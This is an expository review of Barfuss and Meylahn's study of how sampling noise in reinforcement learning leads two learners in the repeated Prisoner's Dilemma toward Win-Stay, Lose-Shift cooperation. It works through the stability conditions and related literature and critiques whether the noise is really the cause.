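# Barfuss and Meylahn on how random fluctuations in learning promote cooperation

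## The repeated game, the learners and the strategies they can settle on

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned the highest rewards. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, asked what makes two such programs cooperate when each learns only for itself and defecting earns a higher reward in the short run. Their main answer was noise. The programs reached robust cooperation about twice as often when they learned from finite samples of play as when they learned from exact averages. Wolfram Barfuss worked at the Tübingen AI Center of the University of Tübingen, and Janusz Meylahn worked in applied mathematics at the University of Twente and at the Dutch Institute of Emergent Phenomena in Amsterdam.

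Researchers disagreed about whether to expect such cooperation. Some studies had found that independent learners, which neither communicate nor model each other, cooperate spontaneously. Others, including Sandholm and Crites's 1996 experiments, suggested that this was unlikely. Several groups therefore designed special algorithms, such as learners that take account of how the opponent is learning or that penalise unequal payoffs. Much of the earlier theory concerned aspiration learning, in which an agent repeats an action if the reward exceeded its aspiration level. Barfuss and Meylahn thought that comparatively little was known about temporal-difference learning, which moves a value estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for what comes next. This method is common in machine learning and is the dominant model for explaining neuroscientific experiments. Recent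 work on pricing algorithms that learn to collude gave the question some urgency.

### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate (c) or defect (d). Each receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S, with T > 1 > 0 > S. Defecting therefore gives an agent a higher payoff in that round whether its partner cooperates (T instead of 1) or defects (0 instead of S), but both agents do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Barfuss and Meylahn used two versions of the game, one with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, the other with T = 1.25 and S = −0.25.

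In a repeated game, agents can base their choices on what happened before. The agents here remember only the last round, which has four possible states, cc, cd, dc and dd, where the first letter is the agent's own move and the second its partner's. A strategy without randomness specifies one move for each state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such strategies.

### The learners

Each agent stores eight state-action values, written q(s, a), which estimate the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. It derives its strategy from these values using the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the higher value, and with probability ε (the exploration rate) it picks one of the two actions uniformly at random. A random pick is the lower-valued action half the time, so the agent takes that action with probability ε/2.

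After each round the agent revises one of its eight numbers, the one for the state it was in and the action it took. The revision rule, known as Expected SARSA, is

q(s, a) ← (1 − α) q(s, a) + α [ r + δ Σ x(a′|s′) q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and x(a′|s′) is the probability that the agent will take action a′ in that state. The sum runs over both actions. The discount factor δ sets how much a reward one round later counts relative to a reward now, so at δ = 0.99 an endless run of mutual cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Each update moves the old estimate a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way toward the new evidence in the square brackets.

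SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. Plain SARSA updates its estimate using the value of the action the agent actually takes next, while the "expected" version averages over the values of both possible actions. The better-known Q-learning uses the higher of the two values. Averaging keeps the randomness of the agent's own next move out of the update, but the update still depends on a single sample of the partner's move in the current round.

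Suppose α = 0.1, δ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and T = 1.5. Both agents cooperated last round, and one agent's values in state cc are 7.98 for cooperating and 8.00 for defecting. The agent defects, as it prefers, and its partner cooperates, so the agent's reward is 1.5 and the new state is dc. If its values there are 5 for cooperating and 7 for defecting, it will defect with probability 0.95. The expected value of the next state is then 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 5 = 6.9. Discounting this to 6.21 and adding the reward gives evidence of 7.71, so the new value of defecting in cc is 0.9 × 8.00 + 0.1 × 7.71 = 7.971.

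This change is less than 0.03, but 7.971 is below 7.98, so the agent now prefers to cooperate after mutual cooperation, and its probability of cooperating there jumps from 0.05 to 0.95. Under ε-greedy choice, a small change in values can abruptly change the strategy, so when two values are close, a single round can decide which strategy the partner faces next.

### Three strategies and one accident

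Three of the sixteen strategies matter most for these learners. The table gives their instructions and, for comparison, those of Tit-for-Tat, the most famous strategy for this game.

| State (own last move, partner's last move) | All-Defect | Grim Trigger | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | d | c | c | c |
| cd | d | d | d | d |
| dc | d | d | d | c |
| dd | d | d | c | d |

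Grim Trigger usually means a strategy that never forgives a defection. With one round of memory, it can only mean "cooperate if both cooperated last round, otherwise defect", so cooperation can resume if both agents happen to cooperate in the same round. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift differs only in that it also cooperates after mutual defection. Its name comes from stating the same rule in terms of payoffs. An agent repeats its move after a win (a payoff of 1 or T) and switches after a loss (0 or S). The strategy is also called Pavlov, the name Nowak and Sigmund (1993) used in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* when they reported its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations.

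Because the agents explore, they are certain to make accidental moves, and what happens next differs greatly between strategies. For example, two agents with the same strategy may be cooperating when one of them defects by chance.

After any round without mutual cooperation, two Grim Trigger agents both defect, and they keep defecting until exploration leads both to cooperate in the same round. This has probability (ε/2)² per round. At ε = 0.1 that is once in 400 rounds on average, whereas the chance that exploration leads at least one of two cooperating agents to defect is almost 10% per round. Over a long run, the pair spends about 2.5% of its time in mutual cooperation.

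Two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift agents also both defect in the next round. The agent that defected by accident earned T, so it repeats its move, while the other earned S and switches to defection. Both then earn 0 and switch back to cooperation, so the accident interrupts mutual cooperation for two rounds.

Two All-Defect agents do not sustain cooperation. If they are placed in state cc, they leave it at once, and if one cooperates by accident, the other still defects. This is why Barfuss and Meylahn treat only Win-Stay, Lose-Shift as robustly cooperative, even though two Grim Trigger agents would cooperate just as well if they never made mistakes.

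When one of two Tit-for-Tat agents defects by accident, it cooperates in the next round, copying its partner's last move, while its partner copies the defection. They then swap roles every round until another accident.

### Stability as mutual best response

When the partner's strategy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary optimization problem with a best action in each of the four states. Together, these actions form its best response. A pair of strategies is stable if each is the best response to the other. Learners that play such a pair and whose values are accurate have no reason to change anything. To find these pairs, Barfuss and Meylahn build a network with one node for each of the 16 × 16 = 256 strategy pairs and draw an arrow from each pair to the pair of best responses to it. A stable pair is a node whose arrow leads back to itself.

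The method comes from *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One* (Meylahn and Janssen, 2022), which used computer algebra to find every possible equilibrium pair in the Prisoner's Dilemma, stag hunt and hawk-dove. Only the pair in which both players use Win-Stay, Lose-Shift could be an equilibrium in all three games. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) had checked by hand the sixteen cases in which both players use the same strategy. They found that All-Defect, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift were each an equilibrium over a range of discount factors. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) found the same three strategies for players who care about their long-run average payoff and occasionally make mistakes.

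Tit-for-Tat is not on the list, although it won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. A Tit-for-Tat partner copies the agent's last move. The agent cooperated in both cc and cd, so in both states the partner will cooperate next and the agent's prospects are identical. The same action must therefore be best in both. But Tit-for-Tat prescribes cooperation after cc and defection after cd, so it cannot be the best response to itself unless the two actions are equally good. Usui and Ueda find that this requires both T + S = 1 and δ = (T − 1)/(1 − S). The T = 1.25 game satisfies T + S = 1, but the two actions are then equally good only at δ = 0.2, far below the 0.98 and 0.99 that Barfuss and Meylahn use.

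A player can do better against Tit-for-Tat by cooperating, which stops the echo. In the T = 1.5 game, each player in an echo earns an average of (1.5 − 0.2)/2 = 0.65 per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Usui and Ueda's formulas imply that unconditional cooperation is the best response to Tit-for-Tat whenever δ exceeds about 0.42. But unconditional cooperation is not stable either. Kim and colleagues point out that the best response to it is to always defect, which is also the best response to itself.

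This notion of stability is stricter than Nash equilibrium, which requires only that neither player could gain by switching to another strategy from the start of the game. Two sufficiently patient Tit-for-Tat players who begin by cooperating are in Nash equilibrium, because without accidents they never reach the states in which Tit-for-Tat prescribes a poor action. A learner has values for those states too. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) makes the same distinction, noting that the values that determine the best response also cover histories off the path of play.

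### How patient the agents must be

Without exploration, the condition for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift takes only a few lines to derive. Both agents play it and both have just cooperated. An agent that keeps cooperating earns

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + …

An agent that defects once and then returns to the strategy earns T, then 0 in the round of mutual defection, and then 1 per round again:

T + 0 + δ² + δ³ + …

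The streams agree from the third round on. Cooperating is better if 1 + δ > T, that is, if

δ > T − 1

Defecting permanently does not help, because the partner then alternates between cooperation and defection, and the agent repeats the same bad trade every two rounds. The other states add no further condition. After dd the partner will cooperate, so the agent faces the same comparison as before. After cd or dc the partner will defect, so cooperating would earn the agent S now and delay the return to cooperation.

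The punishment behind this condition is mild, since a defector who gains T − 1 loses only one round of cooperation, worth δ. Because δ is below 1, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift cannot be stable if T is 2 or more, however patient the players are. Kim and colleagues find the same limit, stated as a cost of cooperation c below 1/2, where T corresponds to 1/(1 − c). Grim Trigger punishes forever, so a defector earns T once and nothing afterwards, and the strategy is stable if δ > (T − 1)/T. In the T = 1.5 game, the more forgiving Win-Stay, Lose-Shift needs more patient players, with δ above 1/2 rather than 1/3.

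These results assume that the agents move simultaneously. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, if players take turns and sometimes make mistakes, every stable cooperative strategy with one round of memory has to randomize, and none is evolutionarily stable.

Usui and Ueda also trained a Q-learner against a fixed partner, in a game equivalent to T = 5/3 and S = −1/3. Against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, it learned Win-Stay, Lose-Shift at δ = 0.9 and All-Defect at δ = 0.2. Both are the best responses, since the threshold is δ = 2/3. Against Grim Trigger at δ = 0.2, the best response is All-Defect, but it learned Grim Trigger. The partner never cooperated again after the learner's first defection, so the learner could try defecting after mutual cooperation only once, and one update was too little to correct its estimate. When the partner made a wrong move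 1% of the time, mutual cooperation recurred and the learner learned All-Defect. The best-response analysis applies to learners with accurate values, which a learner that samples its own play may not have.

### Stability when the agents explore

Barfuss and Meylahn extended the conditions to exploration rates above zero. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is stable if

δ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

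Half of the numerator is the average immediate gain from defecting against a partner who is meant to cooperate but sometimes slips. The denominator has the factor (1 − ε) twice because exploration weakens the reward for cooperating in two ways. The agent's current choice shifts the chance of cooperation in the next round by only 1 − ε, and because agents can slip in that round too, cooperation is worth only 1 − ε more than the alternative.

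For T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, the formula gives a threshold of 0.5 for δ at ε = 0, as before. At ε = 0.1, the numerator is 0.97 and the denominator is 1.62, so δ must exceed about 0.60. The threshold keeps rising with the exploration rate ε, and when ε is above about 0.33, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

Grim Trigger has a limit on both sides:

[2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / {(1 − ε)[2T − ε(S + T)]} < δ < [2S + ε(1 − S − T)] / {(1 − ε)[(2 − ε)S − εT]}

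The lower limit again comes from the temptation to defect on a cooperating partner, and it always lies below the threshold for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. There is also an upper limit because agents can be too patient for Grim Trigger. When an agent is stuck in mutual defection with a Grim Trigger partner, the partner will cooperate by accident in the next round with probability ε/2. If the agent cooperates in that same round, the two return to state cc and may stay there for a long time. For an agent that cares enough about the future, this small chance outweighs the immediate payoff it gives up by cooperating, so defecting after a defection is no longer its best response.

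At ε = 0.01 the upper limit is about 0.986 in the T = 1.5 game and 0.9903 in the T = 1.25 game. Barfuss and Meylahn set δ = 0.99, which falls between the two, when they simulated learning from exact averages. At these settings a return to state cc is worth about 49.7 more than remaining in mutual defection. Multiplied by the 0.005 chance of a slip and discounted by one round, this gives an attempt at cooperation an expected gain of about 0.246. The expected loss, mostly the −S lost when the partner defects as usual, is about 0.20 in the T = 1.5 game and 0.25 in the T = 1.25 game. The gain therefore exceeds the loss in the T = 1.5 game but falls just short of it in the T = 1.25 game. Accordingly, Barfuss and Meylahn found that at ε = 0.01 their simulated learners settled on Grim Trigger in the T = 1.25 game but not in the T = 1.5 game.

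When slips are rare and δ is close to 1, the formula simplifies so that Grim Trigger is stable only if S is below −1/2. Kim and colleagues express the same condition as a cost of cooperation above 1/3. When exploration is very frequent, with ε above roughly 0.4, Grim Trigger becomes stable again even for patient agents, because mutual cooperation would break down too soon for the attempt to be worthwhile.

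All-Defect is always stable. A partner who plays it ignores the agent's actions, so cooperating now cannot improve later rounds, and each round reduces to the one-shot game, in which defection yields the higher payoff. At δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, All-Defect and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift are therefore the two stable pairs in the T = 1.5 game, and Grim Trigger is also stable in the T = 1.25 game. Patience and rare exploration make robust cooperation possible in both games, but permanent defection remains stable too.

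## Learning with and without fluctuations

Whether two patient learners end in permanent defection or in Win-Stay, Lose-Shift depends on the values they start with and on chance events while they learn, as well as on stability. To separate the effect of starting values from that of chance, Barfuss and Meylahn first computed learning without chance events and then simulated learning with them.

### Four kinds of noise

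Intrinsic fluctuations are random variations in what an agent learns, which arise because each update uses a finite sample of play. Suppose a partner cooperates in some state with probability 0.05. Over 20 visits to that state, the agent will see one cooperative move on average, but it has a 36% chance of seeing none and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. In either case, its estimate of what an action earns will be wrong, even though it recorded every round correctly.

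Barfuss and Meylahn distinguish this from three other kinds of noise. One is noise in choices, such as when an exploring agent defects by accident. Its counterpart in evolutionary models is a player who mistakenly copies a less successful strategy.

Payoffs can also be noisy. In *Lévy noise promotes cooperation in the prisoner’s dilemma game with reinforcement learning* (2022), Q-learners played with payoffs disturbed by random amounts from a Lévy distribution, which occasionally produces very large values. They cooperated more than they did with Gaussian noise or no noise. The paper proposes that the disturbances accumulate over repeated updates until defecting agents come to value cooperation more.

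Noise in perception means an agent misreads what happened, for example by mistaking its partner's cooperation for defection. Barfuss and Mann studied learners with inaccurate observations in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning* (2021). Barfuss and Meylahn cite that work as evidence that such errors can speed up learning, stabilize a chaotic learning process and make social dilemmas less severe.

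In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma here, intrinsic fluctuations depend on exploration. The payoffs are fixed and each strategy prescribes a definite move, so without exploration a batch of rounds would contain no randomness. Learners that use exact averages explore just as learners that sample do, but their calculations give every accidental move exactly its expected weight. Comparing the two kinds of learner therefore isolates the effect of sampling error.

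Evolutionary game theory has an older parallel. Its simplest equations describe infinitely large populations, in which more successful strategies always spread. In a finite population, chance also affects who reproduces. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, this drift can spread a cooperative strategy to every member of a small population.

The physicist Tobias Galla found a similar effect in learning. In *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (2009), he let two players update only once every K rounds, so that the batch size K took the place of population size. The fluctuations shrank in proportion to 1/√K, so a batch four times as large halved them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, single runs fluctuated around the path of exact learning, and the average of 1,000 runs at K = 10 reproduced that path. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011),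 Galla gave the players a choice between always cooperating, always defecting and Tit-for-Tat. With exact averages and some forgetting of the past, learning spiralled into a steady mixture of the three. Sampling errors kept pushing the players away from that mixture, which produced lasting cycles between cooperation and defection. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) adds that such errors can keep learners from settling at a Nash equilibrium in other simple games.

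In Galla's simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, exact learning approached a resting point. Adding noise moved players around that point, so the average over many runs hardly changed. Barfuss and Meylahn's learners have more than one stable pair of strategies, and noise can move them from one pair to another, which can change the average outcome.

### Learning from exact averages

Barfuss and Meylahn removed the sampling error by giving each agent the information it would have after an infinite batch. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths developed this method in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018). They describe it as a separation of timescales, in which agents interact infinitely many times before each change of behaviour.

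The agent first works out how good each state is if both agents keep their present strategies forever. That value, v(s), solves

v(s) = r(s) + δ Σ p(s′|s) v(s′)

where r(s) is the agent's expected reward in state s and p(s′|s) is the probability that state s′ comes next. There are four such equations, one for each state, with four unknowns. For each state and action, the agent then takes the expected reward of that action plus δ times the expected value of the next state, and moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way there. It does this for all eight state-action values at once. The only randomness left is in the starting values.

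With exact information and α = 1, both agents switch fully to their best responses at every update, so they follow the arrows of the best-response network. Barfuss and Meylahn searched all values of T, S, ε and δ and found that at most 4 of the 256 strategy pairs (a fraction of 0.015625) lead to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, including the pair in which both agents already play it. Because the game is symmetric, both agents reach it only if successive best responses lead there from each of their starting strategies. The four pairs therefore combine two starting strategies, one of which is Win-Stay, Lose-Shift itself.

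Smaller steps made cooperation much more likely. Barfuss and Meylahn started the deterministic dynamics from 250 random sets of values at δ = 0.99, for many combinations of α and ε. When both α and ε were below about 0.1, 40–50% of the starts led to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in both games. With 250 starts, the sampling error on such a share is about six percentage points either way. When either α or ε was larger, more than half of the starts led to All-Defect.

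Even perfectly informed agents did better when they used only part of their information at each update. With α below 1, old values keep some weight, and an agent can change its move in one state without changing its whole strategy. But even with the best settings, at least half of the starting points did not lead to robust cooperation.

### Learning from batches

Barfuss and Meylahn put the noise back in controlled amounts by letting the agents learn from batches of K rounds. Each agent keeps two tables of state-action values, one for choosing its moves and one for evaluating them. Both tables start with the same random numbers, and learning then repeats four steps.

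1. The agent plays K rounds with the fixed strategy that follows from its acting table. For every action it takes in every state, it records the number of tries, the total reward and the states that came next.
2. During those rounds it keeps revising the evaluation table. The first try of an action in a state gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3, the third 1/4 and so on. This makes the new value a plain average in which the old value counts as one extra observation.
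3. After the last round it computes the average reward for each state and action, and adds δ times the average value of the states that followed, taken from the evaluation table. It moves the acting table a fraction α of the way towards the result.
4. It derives a new strategy from the acting table, copies that table into the evaluation table and clears its records.

Step 2 weights all rounds in a batch equally because the partner's strategy stays fixed throughout the batch, making old rounds as informative as recent ones. As K grows, the averages approach their exact values, and an infinite K gives the deterministic dynamics. Barfuss and Meylahn describe K = 1 as ordinary online learning, in which an agent updates after every round.

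Their printed pseudocode does not quite match that description. If an agent never tries an action in some state during a batch, the pseudocode sets the action's average reward and next-state value to zero, so the update shrinks the old value by a fraction α. At K = 1, this would shrink seven of the eight values in every round, which the ordinary rule leaves unchanged. The equivalence holds only if the program skips untried actions. The difference is smaller with thousands of rounds per batch, but it still matters for states that the agents rarely visit.

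### How often the noisy learners cooperated

In the main simulation, 1,000 pairs of agents started from random values with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.99 and α = 0.3. The batch size was 4096 in the T = 1.5 game and 2048 in the T = 1.25 game. In both games, the share of runs in Win-Stay, Lose-Shift rose above 80%. The shares in All-Defect and Grim Trigger rose at first, then fell, with occasional upward fluctuations.

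These percentages are the share of runs in which both agents have learned the strategy, not the share of rounds in which they cooperate. At ε = 0.1, two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift agents both cooperate in only about 82% of rounds because of accidental moves.

The batch learners took on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, which is about 24 updates at K = 4096 and about 49 at K = 2048. After ten updates at α = 0.3, a starting value retains less than 3% of its original weight. Online learners, which updated after every round, needed on the order of a million rounds and as many updates, but they too ended up cooperating almost always.

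Barfuss and Meylahn used different settings for these calculations, which affects what a comparison can show.

| Learning | α | ε | δ | Starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best responses | 1 | any | any | all 256 strategy pairs | at most 1.6% reach Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
| Exact averages, best settings | below about 0.1 | below about 0.1 | 0.99 | 250 | 40–50% reach Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
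| Batches of 4096 or 2048 rounds | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1,000 | over 80% reach Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
| Online, T = 1.5 game only | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1,000 | almost constant cooperation |

The doubling from 40–50% to over 80% compares the batch learners with the best exact learners. At α = 0.3, more than half of the exact learners' starting points led to All-Defect, so the gap would probably be wider with equal settings.

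The tenfold gain in speed is harder to attribute to batches, because the online agents explored ten times less. Two defecting agents both cooperate by accident once in 400 rounds at ε = 0.1, but once in 40,000 at ε = 0.01, so the online agents had a hundred times fewer chances to learn what follows mutual cooperation. They also had a lower learning rate and discount factor.

### Which settings matter

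Barfuss and Meylahn then repeated the simulation with ten batch sizes from 1,000 to 10,000 and several learning and exploration rates, again with 1,000 runs for each combination. They recorded the share of runs in Win-Stay, Lose-Shift after two million rounds and the time at which that share first reached 40%. In both games the final share was close to 1 for a large proportion of the settings, so the main result does not depend on one particular choice of parameters.

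Few runs ended in cooperation when exploration was too frequent (ε = 0.3), even though Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is stable at that rate when δ = 0.99. (By the stability formula, the threshold for δ is about 0.93 in the T = 1.5 game and 0.51 in the other.) Very rare exploration slowed learning. Higher learning rates sped it up but in some cases lowered the final share.

Barfuss and Meylahn list 0.003, 0.006, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as the values for both α and ε, but their discussion of slow learning refers to ε = 0.03, which is not on the list. The captions of the supplementary plots do not give the values. The two lowest values may be misprints for 0.03 and 0.06, which would make the list more evenly spaced. The difference is large for the learning rate, because two million rounds at K = 10,000 allow only 200 updates. After these, a starting value would keep 55% of its weight at α = 0.003 but less than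 1% at α = 0.03.

The batch size K had no consistent effect across the grid, although batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds produced high cooperation quickly when α and ε were 0.1 or 0.2. This inconsistency is somewhat awkward for an explanation based on noise, since K controls the noise. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 rounds cuts the sampling error by a factor of about three, and at some larger K the results must return to those of exact learning, but the grid does not show where.

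Barfuss and Meylahn also used their results to reinterpret an influential negative finding. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained Q-learners with different memory lengths, ways of storing values and exploration schedules. All of them learned to play optimally against Tit-for-Tat, but they had difficulty against another learner, whose behaviour kept changing. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that the 1996 runs were too short, and that the agents explored too little, for much cooperation to appear. The original results partly fit this explanation, because agents with longer exploration schedules were among the best performers. But Barfuss and Meylahn did not rerun the old experiments, and the 1996 agents also used a different learning rule from theirs.

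### Why noise might favour Win-Stay, Lose-Shift

As an explanation, Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesize that the strategies differ in how well they withstand noise. If sampling errors dislodge agents from All-Defect and Grim Trigger more easily than from Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, runs will gradually collect in that last strategy. The rising and falling shares in the main simulation fit this hypothesis. They left a formal treatment of the fluctuations to future work.

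Noise is not needed to explain Grim Trigger's decline. At ε = 0.1, the strategy is stable only if δ is below about 0.90 in the T = 1.5 game and 0.93 in the T = 1.25 game, but the agents had δ = 0.99. All-Defect is the better test of whether noise matters, because it is stable at every setting and agents with exact information would never leave it.

The numbers for the T = 1.5 game suggest why All-Defect might be vulnerable. Two All-Defect agents that explore at ε = 0.1 are in state cc in only 0.25% of rounds, or about ten times in a batch of 4096. Each agent tries cooperating there about once every two batches. If its value estimates are accurate, it values defection in that state only 0.215 more than cooperation.

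Suppose that both agents cooperate in such a round and that neither does so again in that batch. Each records an average reward of 1 for cooperating after mutual cooperation, when the true average is −0.14. At α = 0.3, this error of 1.14 raises the value of cooperating by 0.34, which is more than the gap. Both agents now cooperate after mutual cooperation, so they have moved from All-Defect to Grim Trigger. They make this mistake together because they learn from the same round. If their values were accurate beforehand, this would happen in about 1% of batches.

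A few lucky rounds are much less likely to mislead two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift agents, because they regularly try both actions in every state. They visit each state in at least 4.75% of rounds. The action they try least often is cooperating after only one of them has cooperated, which they value about 1.0 less than defecting, and even that comes up about ten times per batch. Their weakest preference is for cooperating after cc or dd, which they value 0.32 more than defecting, but they still defect about 167 times per batch after cc and 18 times after dd.

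How easily agents can leave All-Defect by this route also depends on how the program treats untried actions. In about 60% of batches, an All-Defect agent never tries cooperating after mutual cooperation. Under the printed pseudocode, one such batch lowers the value of cooperating there from 6.2 to 4.4. A single lucky round would then raise it only to 5.3, still well below the value of defecting, 6.4. If the program instead leaves the values of untried actions unchanged, agents can still leave All-Defect this way.

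## Whether the fluctuations cause the cooperation

Barfuss and Meylahn infer the role of noise from a comparison. Step by step, the argument is as follows.

1. Exact learning reaches Win-Stay, Lose-Shift from at most about half of the starting values.
2. Learning from samples reaches it in 80–100% of runs.
3. The two kinds of learning differ only in their noise.
4. The noise therefore accounts for the extra cooperation.

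The two percentages are fairly well supported, although they measure different things. The claim that the two kinds of learning differ only in noise has much weaker support, because an agent that learns from a finite batch also leaves some of its values unchanged.

### What the two percentages measure

The two percentages come from different settings, but matching the settings would probably widen the gap.

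The choice of starting values matters more. A basin of attraction is a region of possible values, so the share of starting values that fall inside it depends on the distribution they come from. The article describes the starting values only as random. At δ = 0.99, endless cooperation is worth 100 and endless defection is worth 0, so drawing starting values between 0 and 1 could give a very different share from drawing them between 0 and 100.

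The 80% figure depends on when the simulation stops. Exact learners that reach a stable pair stay there, but sampling learners can leave any pair. If runs outside Win-Stay, Lose-Shift enter it at four times the rate at which runs inside leave it, the share in it tends towards 80% from any starting share. When the share first reached 40%, the sampling learners did no better than the best exact ones. "Twice as often" therefore compares the size of a region with a balance of arrivals and departures at a chosen time. Noise may have produced that balance, but the factor of two is not a fixed measure of its effect.

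### Values that go without updates

Exact learners revise all eight of their values at every update, while sampling learners revise only the values of actions they have tried. In about 60% of the 4096-round batches in the main simulation, an All-Defect agent therefore gathers no evidence about what it would earn by cooperating after mutual cooperation. The figure is 77% for the 2048-round batches used in the T = 1.25 game.

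The online learners explored less (ε = 0.01), so an All-Defect agent would try repeated cooperation only once in eight million rounds. But the learners reached high cooperation in about a million rounds. It is therefore very unlikely that those that left All-Defect did so by first learning, while still defecting, what repeated cooperation earns.

Exact learners use the true long-run value of the next state, whereas sampling learners take it from their own tables, where errors fade slowly if δ is close to 1. Suppose that two All-Defect agents in the T = 1.5 game start with all eight values 20 too high. Exact learning at α = 0.3 removes 30% of every error at the first update, so the value of defecting after mutual cooperation stays 0.215 above that of cooperating. In a batch of 4096 rounds, the running averages remove only about 7% of the error in the next state's value, and the update lowers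 the value of each action the agent tried by about 0.5. If the agent only defected after mutual cooperation, and the program leaves untried values alone, the value of cooperating there does not change and is now higher than that of defecting. The agent then begins to cooperate there without having had a lucky round. If the program shrinks untried values, as the printed pseudocode does, the same batch has the opposite effect.

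On average, missing updates make some values change more slowly than others, and a calculation without randomness can include this effect. This holds even though their timing is random and one could argue that they are part of the intrinsic fluctuations because they also come from finite samples.

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) did this for learners without memory in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*. (Wolfram Barfuss co-wrote both papers.) They point out that infinite-batch models describe a different algorithm from online Q-learning, in which an agent revises only the value of the action it has just taken. Their model multiplies the expected change in each action's value by the probability that the agent chooses that action.

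In the infinite-batch model of a Prisoner's Dilemma equivalent to T = 2 and S = −0.5, both agents settle within a few hundred rounds at cooperating about 23% of the time. In one simulated run of the online algorithm, with δ = 0.8 and initial cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the agents cooperated almost constantly for about two million rounds. Then cooperation collapsed, and the agents eventually fell into lasting oscillations. Agents that nearly always cooperate rarely update their estimate of the value of defecting, so an estimate that is too low can persist for a very long time.

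*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with ε-greedy agents that update after every round. When both agents prefer to defect, they revise the value of defecting almost every round, so it falls quickly while the value of cooperating barely changes, and they soon prefer to cooperate again. If both agents start with the same, sufficiently high values, they stay close to valuing the two actions equally and cooperate more often than not. In the T = 1.25 game, this happens whenever ε is below about 0.55. Geng and colleagues attribute the cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, since defecting remains the better action throughout. Their calculation uses only average updates, so unequal update rates can produce cooperation without any fluctuations.

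Neither result implies that the cooperation in the 2023 simulations was temporary. Agents without memory cannot respond to what their partner did, so defecting is always the better action and any cooperation depends on inaccurate values. With one round of memory, two agents can settle on Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, where accurate values favour cooperation if δ is high enough. The choice rule also matters. Goll and colleagues used Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its value and can become almost zero. Under ε-greedy choice, that probability never falls below ε/2. Even at ε = 0.01, an agent in a Win-Stay, Lose-Shift pair defects after mutual cooperation nearly 5,000 times in a million rounds, which gives it ample opportunity to learn whether defecting is better. The untested value is the one an All-Defect agent gives to cooperating, so missing updates mainly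 affect how learners leave defection.

### From defection to cooperation without chance

Missing updates can also lead learners with memory out of defection. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues proved this in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) for Q-learning in strict self-play, where both players share one table. In the simplest version, the players never explore, so nothing in the process is random. They start in mutual defection and prefer to defect in every state, but they have "optimistic" values for cooperating.

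With payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, the main conditions are

0 < q(dd, c) < δ/(1 − δ²) < q(cc, c) < 1/(1 − δ)

The upper limit is the value of endless cooperation. The middle one is the value of defecting after mutual cooperation for players who then alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The value of defecting after mutual defection must also start below q(cc, c).

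At δ = 0.6, the middle and upper limits are about 0.94 and 2.5. Suppose that α = 0.1 and that the players start with these values:

| State | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| dd | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| cc | 2.0 | 2.2 |

At first both players defect in every round and earn nothing. They revise only the value they assign to defecting after mutual defection, which shrinks by 4% per round. After 17 rounds it has fallen below 0.5, the value they still assign to cooperating, so both players now cooperate after mutual defection.

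The players still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues call this strategy lose-shift. Defecting after mutual cooperation now leads to a round without reward, and within four rounds its estimated value drops from 2.2 to about 1.87. This is below the estimate of 2.0 for cooperating, which the players have never tested, so they start to cooperate after mutual cooperation and reach Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

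From then on they cooperate in every round, because the only value they revise, that of cooperating after mutual cooperation, rises from 2.0 towards 2.5.

Exact learning would prevent cooperation from arising this way, because it would immediately start correcting the players' overestimate of the value of cooperating after mutual defection. That value is below zero when the partner always defects. The overestimate survives because the players act on it only once defecting seems worse.

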